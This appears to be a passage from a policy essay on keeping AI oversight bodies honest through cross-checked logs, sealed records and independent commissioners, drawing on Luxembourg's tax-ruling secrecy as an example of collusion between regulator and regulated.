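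The European Union's AI Office must notify the national authority before each inspection, so those authorities' files could serve as the second record. Suppose the AI Office's log contains 18 inspections for 2028, the national authorities hold 20 notices, and 17 of those notices match logged inspections.

| | In the national authorities' files | Not in their files |
|---|---|---|
| **In the AI Office's log** | 17 | 1 |
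| **Not in the log** | 3 | Unknown |

The archive, which can read the sealed reports, would have to look into four cases. The three notices without a logged inspection may be for visits that were cancelled or never logged. The logged inspection without a notice may mean that the AI Office forgot to tell the national authority, or that nobody made the visit. An auditor who compared the records in only one direction would miss either the unmatched notices or the unmatched inspection.

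Even if all four cases have innocent explanations, nobody can fill in the last cell, because the AI Office could have made a visit without sending a notice or logging a report. Zhao and colleagues accept the same limit for AI agents, since comparing records can't rule out an action that bypassed all of them. With a third source, such as the developers' visitor lists, more people would have to stay silent for a visit to go undetected.

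The second record must also be detailed enough to match against the first. European tax authorities exchange summaries of the rulings they give to companies. A 2021 report by the European Court of Auditors, quoted in Tax Justice Network's *EU and OECD half-measures fail to detect Luxembourg’s shadow tax rulings*, found that some summaries lacked enough detail to understand the rulings, and that states had trouble knowing when to ask for more. A notice to a national authority should therefore give at least the site, the date and the case number.

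### When both sides want silence

Receipts and comparisons work best when the overseer and the developer have opposing interests. *The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven* (Lederman, 2024) describes a case in Luxembourg where the tax office and the companies it oversaw both gained. A tax ruling tells a company in advance how the authorities will tax a transaction. In principle, the tax office wants to collect more and the company wants to pay less. But Luxembourg's rulings saved companies billions, and the country collected a small amount of tax on large sums that would not otherwise have passed through it. Other countries lost revenue and didn't know about the rulings. One official, Marius Kohl, signed most of the thousands that Luxembourg issued.

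Leaks from the accounting firm PwC made the rulings public in November 2014. The number of new rulings later fell sharply. Lederman links the fall to the loss of secrecy, of trust in the authorities and of the authorities' willingness to agree, so publicity alone may not explain it.

In 2021 the Tax Justice Network and several newspapers alleged that advisers were sending Luxembourg's tax office "information letters" setting out the tax treatment their clients wanted. Their unnamed sources said that the office consented by not replying, and that officials telephoned if they disagreed. Agence Europe reported a further allegation that this kept the arrangements out of the exchange of tax rulings between states.

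The Luxembourg government denied the allegation, saying that all its tax agreements were written and binding and that a taxpayer's letter could not count as tacit approval. In a question-and-answer sheet, it added that it kept no statistics on letters from taxpayers. Outsiders therefore can't test the allegation by counting the letters, and they can't tell from the published accounts who is right.

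An AI developer could similarly write to the oversight body that it will start selling a system on 1 May without an assessment unless it hears otherwise. If nobody answers and the inspectors go elsewhere, the system is exempt in practice, but no one has signed an exemption. A log of signed exemptions can therefore be complete and still omit this system.

The law could require the body to log incoming letters as well as its own decisions, and to answer each letter within a fixed time. It should also state that silence is never permission. A developer that relied on silence would then be taking a risk, because a new head of the body could prosecute it for everything it had sold. That risk grows with the size of the penalty and the number of years in which the body can act. It helps explain why the companies supporting TikTok wanted letters in which the department promised to give up its claims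 against them, including under future administrations. Heavy penalties and long time limits would push developers to ask for something in writing, which can leak.

If an official promises an exemption only in conversation, the best evidence is the product itself. A customer or competitor may notice that a system is on sale and ask a court to make the developer show either an assessment or a logged exemption. A developer that has neither is breaking the law, regardless of what the official promised. This doesn't work for a system that a developer uses only internally, because no customer will see it.

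Stricter record-keeping could encourage spoken promises. *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that employees may learn to get around record-keeping duties, and Hicks lists avoiding records among the ways people escape blame. If the allegations about Luxembourg are true, its officials stopped signing rulings and stayed silent instead, soon after other states gained a right to information about the rulings. Requiring a log could make secret exemptions rarer but the remaining ones harder to find.

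### What a leaked exemption proves

Suppose an employee of the developer gives the journalist a signed exemption. Anyone can check the signature, which proves that somebody with the official's private key signed the text, but not when. The official may say that it was a draft he never sent, or that someone stole his key to embarrass him. Emails between the official and the developer, or evidence that the developer acted on the exemption, could counter these claims.

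The journalist must also show that the exemption isn't in the log. She can download every entry and use the root hash to confirm that she has them all, which the auditor in Zhao and colleagues' example couldn't do with the server's lost records. But the entries are commitments, and she can't compute the leaked document's commitment without its random value, so she can't rule out that one of the sealed entries records the exemption.

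If the document has a case number that doesn't appear in the log, the journalist has her proof. Otherwise she needs help from the archive, which could search the documents it holds, or from a court, which could order the body to point to the entry and open it. The court should put the burden of proof on the body, because the body could settle the question in minutes if the entry exists, while the journalist has no way to prove that it doesn't.

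If unlogged exemptions have no legal force, leaking one is worse for the developer than for the official. The document can't protect the developer, and it suggests that the developer knew it needed permission.

A single leak is also little help in estimating the total. The documents that PwC's former employees were accused of leaking covered several hundred companies, but there were thousands of rulings. Similarly, finding one unlogged exemption proves that the log is incomplete, but not how many others are missing.

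### Who acts on an alarm

Treitz and Künnemann leave punishment out of their model, as most designers of logs do. Hicks uses the term "external mechanisms" for the lawsuits, public debate and management decisions through which people act on what a log reveals, and argues that transparency can't be expected to work without them. For certificates, the power to act lies with browser makers, who can block a CA. Blocking a CA is practical because site owners can buy certificates from another one.

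A country with one AI oversight body has no substitute. If other officials stopped recognising its acts, developers would go uninspected, and some of them would be delighted. The penalty therefore has to fall on the exemption, the official or the developer, while the body keeps working:

- A court can declare the exemption invalid and order the developer to stop selling the system.
- A minister or parliament can dismiss the official, or transfer the power to grant exemptions to someone else and leave inspections where they are.
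- Other states can stop accepting the body's exemptions until it explains the missing entry.

All of these responses take longer than a browser update, and they depend on people who may have wanted the exemption kept secret. If the minister asked for the exemption, she is unlikely to dismiss the official who signed it, which leaves only the court or the other states to act.

Hicks is sceptical of fines, because companies can treat them as a cost of business. He expects more from transparency that lets the people affected act themselves. A hospital that learned of an exemption could stop using the system, but it can't react to an exemption that stays sealed for five years. In the meantime, the courts and the archive have to act on the hospital's behalf.

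Hicks points out that before a court admits data as evidence, it considers how the data was collected, transmitted and stored, and that designers should plan for this before anything goes wrong. The law creating the log could make inclusion proofs and witnessed checkpoints admissible in court. It should also name an office to receive alarms and set a deadline for that office to answer publicly. Otherwise, a warning may sit unread, as the first reports about the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 did at Cloudflare.

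### An ordinary register with an independent commissioner

Instead of using a verifiable log, a government could require the oversight body to keep an ordinary register and could appoint an independent commissioner to check it. Britain oversees secret surveillance in roughly this way. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) audits how the authorities obtain communications data, publishes a yearly report and can require public authorities and telecoms companies to help it. Its staff visit a limited number of offices, and Hicks suggests that better logging technology would let such auditors cover more.

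| Problem | Log with witnesses | Register with a commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rewrites an old entry | Monitors can prove it | The commissioner may miss it unless she kept a copy |
| Nobody recorded an exemption | Outsiders need a leak or a refused proof | The commissioner can search emails and question staff |
| An inspector invented a visit | The false report has valid proofs | The commissioner can ask the developer and check travel records |
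| The commissioner is careless or takes orders from the government | Outsiders can still check the log | Outsiders have nothing to check |

The commissioner is clearly better than a log at detecting unrecorded acts. She can ask an official under oath whether he has ever promised to leave a developer alone, and he may be more afraid of lying to her than of leaving a gap in a log. The oversight body is also small enough for her to read every file. At a larger agency where she could read only a tenth of the files, she would have a one in ten chance of reading the relevant one.

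Hicks cites some evidence against relying on publication alone. Research by Ferry and Eckersley on English local authorities found that accountability weakened when the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish datasets, partly because the data came with little context. The same research found that publication can help in countries where official auditors are corrupt, because it lets the public bypass them. A log is therefore most useful where the commissioner is weak, although the courts that should act on an alarm may be weak there too.

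A government can have both a log and a commissioner who inspects, and each makes the other more effective. If the commissioner announces on Friday that she will visit on Monday, officials with an ordinary register have a weekend to write the missing records and date them last spring. With a log, the checkpoints would show that those records were added that weekend. She could also compare the log with the national authorities' files, since she would be allowed to read the sealed reports. Her own visits should be logged too, because an oversight body that can persuade a developer to keep quiet may try the same with her.
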